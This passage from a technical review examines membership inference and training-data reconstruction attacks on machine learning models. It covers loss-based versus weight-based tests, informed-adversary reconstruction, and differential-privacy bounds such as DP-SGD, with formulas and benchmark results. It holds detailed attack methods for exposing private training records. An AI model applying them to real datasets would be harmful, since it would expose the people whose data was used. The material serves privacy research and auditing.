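Chen and colleagues also point out that draws from the true posterior are not private in many basic models, including Gaussian mean estimation and linear regression. This is compatible with Zhou and Liu's results, which assume bounded data. In the Gaussian mean model with 434 records, replacing a value of 0 with 1,000 moves the posterior mean by 2.3, or 48 posterior standard deviations, and a single draw would reveal the change. A developer can prevent this by clipping every value to a fixed range before training. The range must not depend on the private data, or choosing it leaks information too. Similarly, Maciazek's guarantee assumes the developer chose settings such as $r$ and $s$ without looking at the private data.

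The guarantees above also assume exact sampling, while Markov chain Monte Carlo only approaches the posterior. Suppose the sampler's distribution assigns every set of outcomes a probability within $\gamma$ of the correct one, for every possible dataset. An exact guarantee of $\varepsilon$ then becomes an approximate one with the same $\varepsilon$ and

$$\delta=(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\gamma.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.001$, this gives a $\delta$ of about 0.004, already more than $1/434$. The errors add up over repeated draws. Developers rarely have a proven value of $\gamma$, because the usual convergence checks cannot rule out every failure.

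Successive draws from a Markov chain also depend on one another, so a developer cannot add up their divergences as if the draws were independent. Variational approximations are often narrower than the posterior, so their draws contain less randomness to hide a record. Zhou and Liu leave the privacy of Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference to future work.

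## Do weights improve membership inference?

Researchers disagree about whether access to a model's weights makes membership inference more accurate. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved in 2019 that the best possible test needs only the model's losses if training produces parameters distributed like a Bayesian posterior, which ordinary training does not. Later attacks have used weights to outperform loss-based tests, mainly when the attacker knew almost all the training data or could not imitate the training run.

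### A test that needs only the loss

Let $p(\theta)$ be the distribution of parameters that training would produce from all the other records. Under the temperature model of training, adding the record $x$ multiplies this distribution by $e^{-\ell(\theta,x)/T}$ and rescales the result:

$$p(\theta\mid x\text{ in the data})=\frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,x)/T}\,p(\theta)}{\int e^{-\ell(t,x)/T}\,p(t)\,dt}.$$

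Any two parameter settings with the same loss on $x$ get the same factor, so no other difference between them can reveal whether $x$ was in the data. Suppose the attacker starts with a probability $\lambda$ that it was. Bayes' rule divides the expression above by $p(\theta)$, which cancels, and the log-odds of membership become

$$\frac{\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)}{T}+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},\qquad \tau(x)=-T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,x)/T}\,p(t)\,dt.$$

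The threshold $\tau(x)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without $x$ typically have on it. A loss below the threshold makes membership more likely than the attacker first thought.

In the Gaussian model of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, suppose the attacker knows that 2 and 4 were in the data and wants to know whether 9 was too. The developer releases one posterior draw, $\theta=3$. Without the 9, draws would centre on 2, which puts the threshold for the loss on 9 at about 18.5. The actual loss is half the squared distance between 9 and $\theta$, or 18. This seems high for a training record, but it is slightly below the threshold, so the probability of membership rises from 50% to 63%. If the draw had been 3.75, the loss would have been 13.8 and the probability 99%.

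An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average this probability over the possible training sets. The formula of Lassila and colleagues shows that this average depends on the released model, since training sets that explain the model well count for more. Under the temperature model, these weightings also depend on $\theta$ only through losses. The attacker may therefore have to query other records as well as $x$, but still does not need the parameters.

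The theorem fits Bayesian releases better than the ordinary networks in the 2019 experiments, because an exact posterior draw follows the assumed distribution with $T=1$. If a developer publishes several independent draws, an attacker who knows the other records adds up $\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)$ over the draws, which again takes only losses. The evidence grows with each draw, as it did in the membership test on Gaussian processes. These results concern a record that the attacker already has. To search for unknown records, the reconstruction attacks in earlier sections follow gradients computed from the parameters.

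### Estimating the threshold

The crudest approximation of $\tau(x)$ uses the same threshold for every record. Sablayrolles and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, and correctly classified 77.1% of an equal mix of members and non-members. They then estimated a separate threshold for each image from 30 reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Accuracy rose only to 77.6%. On a ResNet trained on half of ImageNet, the single threshold was 90.4% accurate, but this fell to 68.0% when the network was trained with random flips and strong crops.

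One of their own tests does use the parameters. The attacker trains a second model on separate data, giving parameters $\theta_0$, and scores the record by

$$-(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_0,x).$$

For a logistic regression on 400 images, half of them members, this test was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for the single loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the score is a first-order estimate of how much lower the record's loss is at $\theta$ than at $\theta_0$, and the attacker could get the same information by querying both models. The test also fails on neural networks, since two networks can compute the same function with completely different weights.

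Later query attacks put more effort into estimating the threshold. LiRA (Carlini et al., 2022) trains many reference models with and without the record and compares the target's output with the outputs of both groups. BASE, an attack by Lassila and colleagues, replaces the integral in $\tau(x)$ with an average over reference models. It matched or beat LiRA and a newer attack called RMIA in most of their tests, although LiRA improved considerably when it had many reference models. Lassila and colleagues also prove that RMIA, at one of its settings, ranks records exactly as BASE does. At that setting RMIA, one of the strongest query attacks, therefore approximates the 2019 rule, though its designers started from a different argument.

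The theorem has also influenced which attacks researchers study. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* cites it to justify covering only query attacks, arguing that they are nearly as effective as attacks on the weights.

### What stochastic gradient descent changes

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reply in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training does not produce the distribution that the theorem assumes. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of records. This randomness keeps the weights moving around a minimum of the loss, and their distribution there has a different shape from a posterior.

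A posterior is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Stochastic gradient descent pulls the weights back more strongly in those directions, but its batch noise is also larger there. In Suri and colleagues' analysis, the two effects cancel when the learning rate is small and there is no weight decay, so the weights scatter about equally in every direction.

To see why this matters, let $\theta_0$ now be the minimum for the other records alone, and let $H$ be the Hessian (the curvature matrix) of the average loss. Adding $x$ to $N$ records moves the minimum by about $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell/N$. If the scatter has the shape of a posterior, the part of the log-odds that depends on the released weights is proportional to

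$$-(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla\ell,$$

which is the drop in the record's loss. If the scatter is equal in all directions, it is proportional to

$$-(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell.$$

The Hessian no longer cancels, and the loss alone does not determine the answer.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the average loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The gradient of the record's loss is (1, 1), so moving either weight down by 0.1 lowers that loss by about 0.1. If the weights are drawn from a posterior, both moves are equally good evidence of membership. If both weights scatter equally, the move in the second counts 100 times as much, because training on the record would have shifted that weight 100 times as far as the first, making the shift much easier to tell from noise.

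Both papers use Bayes' rule and agree that the optimal test compares how probable the weights are with and without the record. They disagree about how a non-Bayesian model's weights are distributed. Suri and colleagues' distribution is also an approximation. It assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled into a steady state, that individual losses are close to the average, and that removing one record leaves the curvature and the lowest loss unchanged. The last two assumptions are least plausible for unusual records, which tend to be the most exposed.

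### The inverse-Hessian attack

Suri and colleagues turn their analysis into an attack. Without weight decay, its score is

$$\frac{\ell(\theta,x)}{1+\mu}-\frac1\eta\Bigl[\frac1N\bigl\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\bigr\|^2+2\bigl(H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)\bigr)^\top\bigl(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the momentum (the share of each step carried over into the next), and $L_0$ is the loss on the other records, divided by $N$. A higher score means that the record is more likely to be a member. Oddly, the first term rises with the loss, but Suri and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that the bracket usually outweighs it.

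The attacker needs every other training record to compute $\nabla L_0$, and much of the attack's power comes from having those records. If training has converged, the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. For a non-member, the known records are the whole training set, so $\nabla L_0$ is zero and the bracket is positive. For a member, the known records are missing one gradient, so $\nabla L_0$ is $-\nabla\ell/N$ and the bracket has the same size but is negative. Real training stops short of exact convergence, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

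The experiments used small models because the full Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. In the first task, a network with 32 hidden neurons sorted shopping records from Purchase-100, each with 600 features, into 100 categories. In the second, a linear model trained on squared error distinguished odd digits from even ones. In the third, a network with six hidden neurons classified clothing images from FashionMNIST. For each task, Suri and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of the data, so LiRA had 127 reference models for each target.

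The first number in each cell below is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the share of members detected when the attacker wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members.

| Attack | Purchase-100 | Odd or even digits | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.507, 1.0% |
| Self-influence (uses weights) | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.507, 1.0% |
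| LiRA | 0.644, 4.7% | 0.568, 2.8% | 0.578, 3.0% |
| Inverse-Hessian attack | 0.703, 13.7% | 0.542, 2.6% | 0.594, 4.1% |

The inverse-Hessian attack was clearly the best on the shopping data, narrowly the best on clothing, and slightly worse than LiRA on digits. The self-influence attack, which also uses the weights and the Hessian but not the other training records, did no better than the single loss threshold.

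Suri and colleagues tested how much their attack depends on knowing the other training records, using a smaller version of the shopping data. With all of those records, the attack had an AUC of 0.791 and detected 19.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 90% of them, it had an AUC of 0.733 and detected 4.2%, and with 80%, 0.692 and 1.6%. LiRA, which does not need the other records, scored 0.743 and 2.8%. An outsider who knows only 80% of the training data would therefore do better with LiRA. Suri and colleagues present their attack as a tool for auditors, who have the data and would rather not set some aside for reference models.

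Suri and colleagues also gave two query attacks the same knowledge of the other records. These attacks had AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, both below the 0.791 of the attack that uses the weights, and they attribute the gap to the weights. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 in this comparison with less knowledge, so neither of the two was close to the best possible query attack. Both used only reference models trained without the record being tested, while ordinary LiRA also uses models trained with it. The comparison does not show how much of the gap a better query attack could close, and Suri and colleagues say they do not know the limit of such attacks.

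The attack also depends on a damping constant, which the attacker adds to the curvature to make the Hessian invertible. On a four-layer network, the attack's AUC was 0.691 with the usual constant and 0.768 with a larger one, both below LiRA's 0.843. However, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack with the larger constant detected 12.1% of members, compared with 9.1% for LiRA.

The inverse-Hessian attack and LiRA often flag different records. At a false-positive rate of 30% on the smaller shopping dataset, each detected about 65% of members, but they gave the same answer for only 44% of members. An auditor who runs only a loss-based test could therefore miss exposed records that a weight-based test would find.

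### Weights as a substitute for reference models

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) is another attack that uses weights, but it doesn't require the exact training set. It starts from the KKT equation that Haim and colleagues used for reconstruction. The attacker has a pool of candidate records that includes the training set, and solves only for the multipliers on the records' gradients. The solution is unique if the pool has fewer records than the network has parameters and the gradients are linearly independent. Members should receive large multipliers and non-members small ones, though by the same theory a member far from the margin also gets a small one. In practice, the attacker splits the weights into blocks of about 150,000, fits each block separately and averages the results.

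Golbari and colleagues compared this with LiRA on ResNet-18 classifiers. LiRA depends on reference models that resemble the target, so the researchers removed the information needed to build them, first one piece at a time and then all at once. The table shows the share of members detected on the CINIC-10 image dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
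|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Non-members from the same source as the training data | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of members in the pool | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

At a very low false-positive rate, the loss-based attack, LiRA, detected about twice as many members as the weight-based ImpMIA when it had full information. LiRA still detected more when any one of the three pieces of information was missing, and detected fewer only when all three were missing. Even then, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.88 for LiRA and 0.87 for ImpMIA, so the weights helped mainly at very low false-positive rates.

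These results are compatible with the 2019 theorem, which assumes that the attacker can calculate the threshold. An attacker who can't train realistic reference models can't estimate it well, and the weights then provide evidence that is missing from the loss. How often this happens with open weights depends on what else the developer publishes, since a paper or training script may list the training settings. The attacker must also have the pool, though Golbari and colleagues report that ImpMIA remains competitive when the pool contains only 10% of the training set.

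*DocMIA* (2025) tested models that answer questions about scanned documents. An attack using a single loss threshold was less than 60% accurate on most of the models, and attacks that fine-tune the model on a document and measure how it responds did better. This shows that one threshold for all documents works poorly, but the theorem requires a separate threshold for each document, which the loss-based attack did not have.

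As of December 2026, there seems to be no published comparison on a large network that gives a weight-based attack and the strongest loss-based attack the same information. Suri and colleagues' informed comparison used small models and weak query attacks, and Golbari and colleagues' attack does not use the training settings even when they are available.

### Bayesian networks as targets and as tools

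Unlike these experiments, Galinkin's tests attacked Bayesian networks, and the dropout-based ones were more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary networks. Galinkin suggests that the dropout-based networks are much more confident on records they were trained on than on new ones.

The design makes it hard to attribute the difference to Bayesian inference. The comparison networks had no dropout, so any effect of dropout during training cannot be separated from the effect of averaging over parameter settings. Earlier researchers had recommended dropout as a defence against membership inference. Galinkin also reports test accuracy but not training accuracy, so the Bayesian versions may have fitted their training data more closely. The paper reports no repeat runs to show how much its figures vary.

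The attacker saw only the target's outputs, so the experiment also does not test whether access to the weights helps, or how much a released posterior draw reveals.

Bayesian methods can also help someone attack a non-Bayesian model. The attack in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* trains one reference model without the record and fits a Laplace approximation to its last-layer weights. The attacker then draws many settings of these weights and computes how confidently each one classifies the record. The average estimates the confidence of a target that was not trained on the record, and the spread indicates whether the target's actual confidence is unusual. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attack detected 35.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. LiRA detected 23.2% with eight reference models, which took eight times as much computation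 to train.

The advantage shrinks when the attacker uses more reference models. With 64 each, a version of the Bayesian attack detected 45.6% and LiRA 43.3%. Posterior draws capture uncertainty about the weights for one training set, but measuring how the result would change with different training data requires more reference models. With only one, the attack does not account for this second source of variation, so it may underestimate its false-positive rate.

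The posterior in this attack is that of the attacker's reference model, and the attack does not use the target's weights. The improvement comes entirely from better estimating how a model trained without the record would behave, and $\tau(x)$ serves the same purpose in the 2019 rule.

### From membership to reconstruction

An attacker with a sufficiently accurate membership test can also reconstruct records by applying the test to every candidate. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, work out how accurate the test must be. In their setting, the attacker designs the data distribution by listing $N^2/\delta$ candidate records, and the $N$ training records are drawn at random from this list. Here $\delta$ is a small failure probability, unrelated to differential privacy. The list is long enough that the training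 set rarely contains the same candidate twice.

After training, the attacker tests the whole list and keeps every candidate that passes. If the test accepts a non-member with probability at most $\delta^2/N^2$, the expected number of false records is at most

$$\frac{N^2}{\delta}\times\frac{\delta^2}{N^2}=\delta.$$

Therefore, with probability at least about $1-\delta$, every record the attacker keeps is a real training record. If the test detects a share $q$ of the training records on average, the attacker recovers about $qN$ of them. The proof works for any training method and any test, whether the test uses weights or only losses.

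The required false-positive rate is extremely low. For 100 training records and $\delta=0.01$, the list has a million candidates, and the test may wrongly accept only one non-member in 100 million. At the 0.01% rate in Golbari and colleagues' experiments, the attacker would keep about 100 false records alongside at most 100 real ones.

Even a perfect test would not make this a practical attack, because a real attacker does not choose the distribution of the training data and rarely has a finite list that contains all of it. Without such a list, the attacker would have to test every possible input, which is impossible for photographs.

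Levi and Dagan also prove a result for very large sets of records, but it relies even more on designed data. They divide the possible records into categories, and within each category they force large blocks of a record's values to share the same sign. The attacker can then read the sign of each block from the trained parameters, build one candidate per category and test only those. For a class of problems with convex losses, they prove that any method that learns accurately on every distribution must allow a constant fraction of its training records to be reconstructed on at least one distribution of this kind. The proof needs the number of values in each record to grow faster than $N^8$, which for 100 training records is more than $10^{16}$ values, ignoring constants. The theorem does not estimate the risk to a particular model trained on ordinary data.

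## What can an attacker who knows most of the data recover?

Someone who knows every record in a dataset except one can recover the missing record from a total, even if the total reveals little to anyone else. If three numbers sum to 15, an outsider cannot tell whether they are {2, 4, 9} or {5, 5, 5}, but someone who knows that two of them are 2 and 4 can subtract those and get 9. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied this situation for trained models in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). Their informed attacker has the parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record.

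Few real attackers know that much. Balle and colleagues chose this attacker because a defence that stops it also stops anyone who knows less. Differential privacy protects against the same attacker, since its definition compares datasets that differ in one record.

### Solving for the missing record

In an earlier example, the best-fitting line for the points (0,1), (0,−1), (1,2) and (1,0) was $f(x)=x$. Suppose an attacker has this line and the first three points. At the least-squares optimum, the residuals (real output minus predicted output) sum to zero, and so do the residuals multiplied by their inputs. The known residuals are 1, −1 and 1, so the missing one is −1. The known residuals times their inputs sum to 1, so the missing input times −1 must equal −1, and the missing input is 1. The line predicts 1 there, so the missing output is $1-1=0$, and the attacker has recovered (1,0) from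 the line's two parameters and the other three points.

Balle and colleagues prove a general version for generalised linear models, which include linear, ridge and logistic regression. Each input vector $x$ starts with a 1 for the intercept, and a function $g^{-1}$ turns $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ into a prediction. Let $\lambda\theta$ be the gradient of the regulariser. From the known records, the attacker computes

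$$v=\sum_{\text{known}}\bigl(g^{-1}(\langle x_n,\theta\rangle)-y_n\bigr)\,x_n+\lambda\theta.$$

If training has converged, the missing record's gradient must cancel $v$, so $v=\bigl(y-g^{-1}(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\bigr)x$. The first entry of $x$ is 1, so the first entry of $v$ is the missing residual, and

$$x=\frac{v}{v_1},\qquad y=g^{-1}(\langle x,\theta\rangle)+v_1.$$

(The label formula printed in the paper multiplies the two parts of $v_1$ where it should add them, and would give an output of 1 in the example.)

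The attack works equally well on models that overfit and models that generalise. It fails if the model predicts the missing record exactly, because $v$ is then zero. For example, someone who knows the point (0,0) and the line $f(x)=x$ learns only that the other point lies on the line. The exact posterior reveals the missing record even in this case. Wynne proved that it determines six sums, and subtracting the known record from them leaves the missing input and output. With two records missing, the attack on the parameters has twice as many unknowns and no additional equations.

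The attacker also needs precise parameter values. In the regression of 434 children's test scores, rounding the slope to two decimal places can shift the total of the predictions by 217 points, which is too large an error to recover any single child's score. A weights file stores enough digits to avoid this. Averaging 1,000 posterior draws, however, gives the missing child's residual only to within about 12 points, when a typical residual is about 18. An informed attacker would therefore learn more from one exact point estimate than from 1,000 draws.

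### A network that maps weights to records

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to do the inversion. The attacker first trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one extra record from a separate collection. The attacker then trains a reconstructor network to predict the extra record from each shadow model's weights, and applies it to the released weights to estimate the unknown record.

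Balle and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, with about 8,000 parameters for MNIST digits and 55,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker knew 10,000 digits or 5,000 photographs. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 models, each with a different missing image. They counted an attack as successful if its average squared error per pixel was below the average distance from a missing image to the most similar image the attacker had. This criterion compares averages, so it does not measure the share of images recovered.

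| Attack | Error on digits | Error on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Some layers' weights only | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Model outputs instead of weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Released model uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Unknown starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

On photographs, the attack on outputs had four times the error of the attack on weights, though Balle and colleagues call it only marginally worse. Neither larger classifiers nor a larger known set made much difference, and the attack still recovered photographs when the attacker knew 50,000 others. Extra photographs from a different source, CIFAR-100, worked about as well as ones from the same source. The attacker needed around 8,000 shadow models for digits and 10,000 for photographs.

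The attacker's biggest obstacle was not knowing the starting weights. For images of digits, even training 5 million shadow models, with 500 random starts for each of 10,000 images, did not help. Keeping a random start secret therefore protects models trained from scratch, but not models fine-tuned from public weights. Not knowing the batch order also made the attack harder, especially at high learning rates.

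ReLU was a problem for photographs but not for digits. Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues, in *Mnemonist* (2023), explain why. In the first layer, each training step changes a neuron's input weights by a multiple of

$$R'(h)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the record, $h$ is the neuron's weighted input and $R'$ is the slope of the activation function. A sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped function, always has a positive slope, so every neuron stores some of the record. ReLU has a slope of zero when the neuron is off, and the neuron then stores nothing.

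They compared sigmoid and ReLU on CIFAR-10 with 20 sets of starting weights. The reconstruction loss, which adds the squared and absolute errors, was around 0.03 with sigmoid and between 0.05 and 0.29 with ReLU. A viewer can confidently match a reconstruction to the real image when the loss is below about 0.15, so ReLU defeated the attack for some starting weights and only weakened it for others. Shamsabadi and colleagues also improved the attack by finding the neurons that store the record and training the reconstructor on those alone. Developers can't rely on ReLU as a defence, especially since Haim and colleagues recovered photographs from ReLU networks by a different method.

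### Computing a posterior over the data

The reconstructor network learns from its extra records what plausible records look like. An attacker can also state such knowledge explicitly as a data prior and compute a posterior over the data, as Balunović and colleagues' attacker does with gradients. This works whether or not the released model is Bayesian. If it is, there are two posteriors, the developer's over the parameters and the attacker's over the data. Suppose a developer fits the Gaussian mean model to 2, 4 and 9 and publishes one posterior draw, $\theta=3$. For an attacker who knows the 2 and the 4 but not the third record, $x$, the draw has mean $(6+x)/4$ and variance $1/4$. The attacker therefore estimates $x$ as $4\times3-6=6$, with a standard deviation of 2. If the attacker's data prior is a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the posterior over $x$ centres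 on 5.5, well short of the real 9. The average of 100 draws would give $x$ to within about 0.2.

*Data reconstruction from machine learning models via inverse estimation and Bayesian inference* (Hartoyo, Ciupek and colleagues, 2024) samples from a posterior distribution over the data for ordinary models. Its Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler proposes candidate records using the model's predicted class probabilities, so it needs the model's outputs but not its weights. In tests that included heart disease records and neural networks, the reconstructed data were closer to the real distribution when the assumed prior and the model were more accurate. New models trained on the reconstructed data performed about as well as the originals. These results are evidence that the attack recovers the distribution, not individual patients' records, and an accurate prior already gives the attacker much of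 that distribution without the model.

Knowing how a population's attributes depend on one another can also help with membership inference. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a model of these dependencies and a dataset's published averages. Standard tests treat the attributes as independent, so they count the same evidence twice if one attribute repeats another. The new attack avoids this double counting, and it outperformed two standard tests on five benchmark populations.

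Developers can run the same calculation to choose what to publish. In *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026), Bell, Johnston and colleagues consider an attacker who computes the data posterior and makes the guess with the lowest expected loss. In one example, a medical result is positive with probability 1/4, and the attacker's loss is 10 for missing a positive and 1 for a false alarm. With no release, the attacker guesses "positive" and has an average loss of 0.75. Suppose the developer publishes the result but reverses it with probability 3/13. A published negative leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a positive, so either guess has an expected loss of 10/11. The attacker's average loss stays at 0.75, but the release lowers a statistician's error rate from 50% to 37% when judging which of two populations the patient came from.

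This protection depends on how serious each mistake is assumed to be. If both are equally serious, the attacker's error rate falls from 25% without the release to 23% with it. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who knows more about the patient than the assumed prior allows.

### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues define a guarantee that holds for every attack method. A training procedure $M$ is $(\eta,\gamma)$-reconstruction robust for a data prior if, whatever the known records $D_-$ and the attack $R$,

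$$\Pr\bigl[\text{error}(x,\,R(M(D_-\cup\{x\})))\le\eta\bigr]\le\gamma.$$

The probability is over both the draw of the missing record $x$ from the prior and the randomness in training. The developer chooses how to measure error and how small an error $\eta$ counts as a breach.

Let $\kappa$ be the success rate of the best guess without the model. Under pure differential privacy,

$$\gamma\le\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

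To see why, imagine replacing the missing record with a fixed one before training. The model then contains nothing about the missing record, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$. Putting the real record back makes any outcome at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photographed car whose number plate has four digits. With 10,000 equally likely plates, $\kappa$ is 0.0001. At $\varepsilon=4$, the attacker has at most a 0.55% chance of recovering the plate. At the same $\varepsilon$, an attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets could be right 98% of the time. Preventing reconstruction can need less noise than hiding membership, because the attacker needs roughly 13 bits of information to reconstruct the plate and only one to determine membership.

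The advantage disappears if the attacker has other information. An attacker who has narrowed the plate to two candidates faces a problem as easy as membership inference. Balle and colleagues prove that values of $\varepsilon$ much smaller than the number of dimensions make reconstruction very unlikely when the attacker knows only a limit on the record's length. For example, if a record has 784 values and length at most 1, and an error of 0.5 or less counts as a breach, then $\kappa$ is $2^{-784}$, and even $\varepsilon=500$ leaves almost no chance of success. But an attacker who knows that the record is a handwritten digit has a far larger $\kappa$, and a developer can rarely be sure how much attackers know.

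### Noise in gradient training

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the procedure

1. picks a random batch of records,
2. shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed length $C$,
3. adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry,
4. moves the parameters using the noisy sum.

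An informed attacker who sees the noisy sum can subtract the known gradients, which leaves the missing record's gradient, of length at most $C$, plus the noise.

Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, give a simple bound for Gaussian noise. For $T$ steps that each use the full dataset, the success rate is at most

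$$\gamma=\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal distribution. The next table applies this with $\sigma=1$. At $\delta=0.00001$, one step has an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 and nine steps about 16.7.

| Equally likely candidates | Guess without the model | After 1 step | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
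| 2 | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 4.0% |

After nine steps, the general bound $\kappa e^\varepsilon+\delta$ exceeds 100% in every row, so it is useless here. Real training takes many more steps and needs more noise at each step. To match the first column over 1,000 steps, $\sigma$ would have to be about 32.

Hayes and colleagues derived a bound that also covers random batches, and built an attack to test it. The attacker has a list of candidates and computes each one's gradient at every step. After subtracting the gradients of the known examples, the attacker picks the candidate whose gradients best match the remainder. Hayes and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network whose last layer was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs. With 10 candidates, the attack came close to the bound, so no attack could do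 much better. At $\varepsilon=10$ the network's accuracy was 89%, compared with 94% without differential privacy. At that $\varepsilon$, the formula above limits the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate to about 76% with 10 candidates and 4.3% with 10,000.

Reconstruction risk depends on more than the value of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=4$ with 100 steps and 10 candidates, the bound was about 20% when each batch held 1% of the records and 35% when it held 99%. The attack reached about 15% and 32%, respectively. Kaissis and colleagues explain that two procedures can have the same privacy guarantee at one pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but different guarantees at every other pair. In their comparison with 10,000 steps, the difference between batch sizes disappeared.

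These bounds assume that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, but someone who downloads a model usually sees only the final weights. The bounds also hold for that weaker attacker, though they probably overstate the risk. Hayes and colleagues report that the reconstructor network failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attack that used all the gradients but had no candidate list began to work on digits only at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000, and on photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. Unlike the bounds, which hold for any attack, these results apply only to the two attacks tested.

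Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that one bound of this kind also covers attribute inference and singling out a person. They apply it to the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which was released with an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's success rate by more than 99 percentage points. The limit falls to 73 points under an analysis using Rényi divergence and to 52 under theirs. With their bound, a developer can add about 20% less noise for the same risk. In one text classification task, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

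### How far off must the attacker be?

A success rate suits a number plate, which the attacker either reads or does not. For an age or an income, the size of the error is more informative. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, bound it from below. If the missing value lies in a range of width $w$ and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is at most $\varepsilon$, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least

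$$\frac{w^2}{4(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=2$, an attacker's typical error in estimating an age between 0 and 100 is at least about 20 years. Under pure differential privacy with the same $\varepsilon$, a membership attacker could be right 88% of the time.

The bound applies only to unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the right answer whatever the record is. An attacker with a data prior shifts guesses towards common values and is therefore biased. If the ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, anyone who guesses the average without looking at the model is typically 15 years off, which is already a smaller error than the bound allows. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the attack on generalised linear models had a smaller error on some images than a related bound allowed, and they suggest bias as the reason.

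*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) removes this restriction. Its attacker sees every training step, knows all the other records and the population's distribution, and may use any method. The paper bounds how many bits training reveals about a record, using only the batch sampling rates and noise levels. It then combines this bound with the uncertainty in the population to get a lower bound on the attacker's error. For a single value with a bell-curve distribution and standard deviation $s$, a leak of $b$ bits leaves a typical error of at least $s\,2^{-b}$. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a one-bit leak leaves a typical error of at least 7.5 years. On four image datasets, the bounds still guaranteed some error at $\varepsilon$ above 10. The bounds apply to the average error over the population, so the error on a particular record can be smaller.

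### Noise on the sums of a regression

A Bayesian regression uses the data only through a few sums, so a developer can add noise once to those sums instead of to the gradients. Bernstein and Sheldon proposed this for Bayesian linear regression in 2019.

In the test-score model, suppose that the number of families is public and the developer rescales both scores to lie between −1 and 1, using ranges fixed in advance. Replacing one family changes the other five sums by at most 8 in total, so adding Laplace noise of scale 8 to each sum gives pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$. The noise has a standard deviation of about 11.3, or about 570 IQ points on the mothers' total if the range for IQ is 50 to 150. An attacker who subtracts the other 433 mothers' scores gets an estimate of the remaining score that could be off by hundreds of points. The average is the total divided by 434, so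 the same noise moves it by only about 1.3 points.

Bernstein and Sheldon treat the true sums as unknown and sample them together with the regression parameters, so the posterior includes the uncertainty from the noise. A user who treated the noisy sums as exact would get a posterior that was too narrow. With 20 families, a noisy sum of squares could also be negative.

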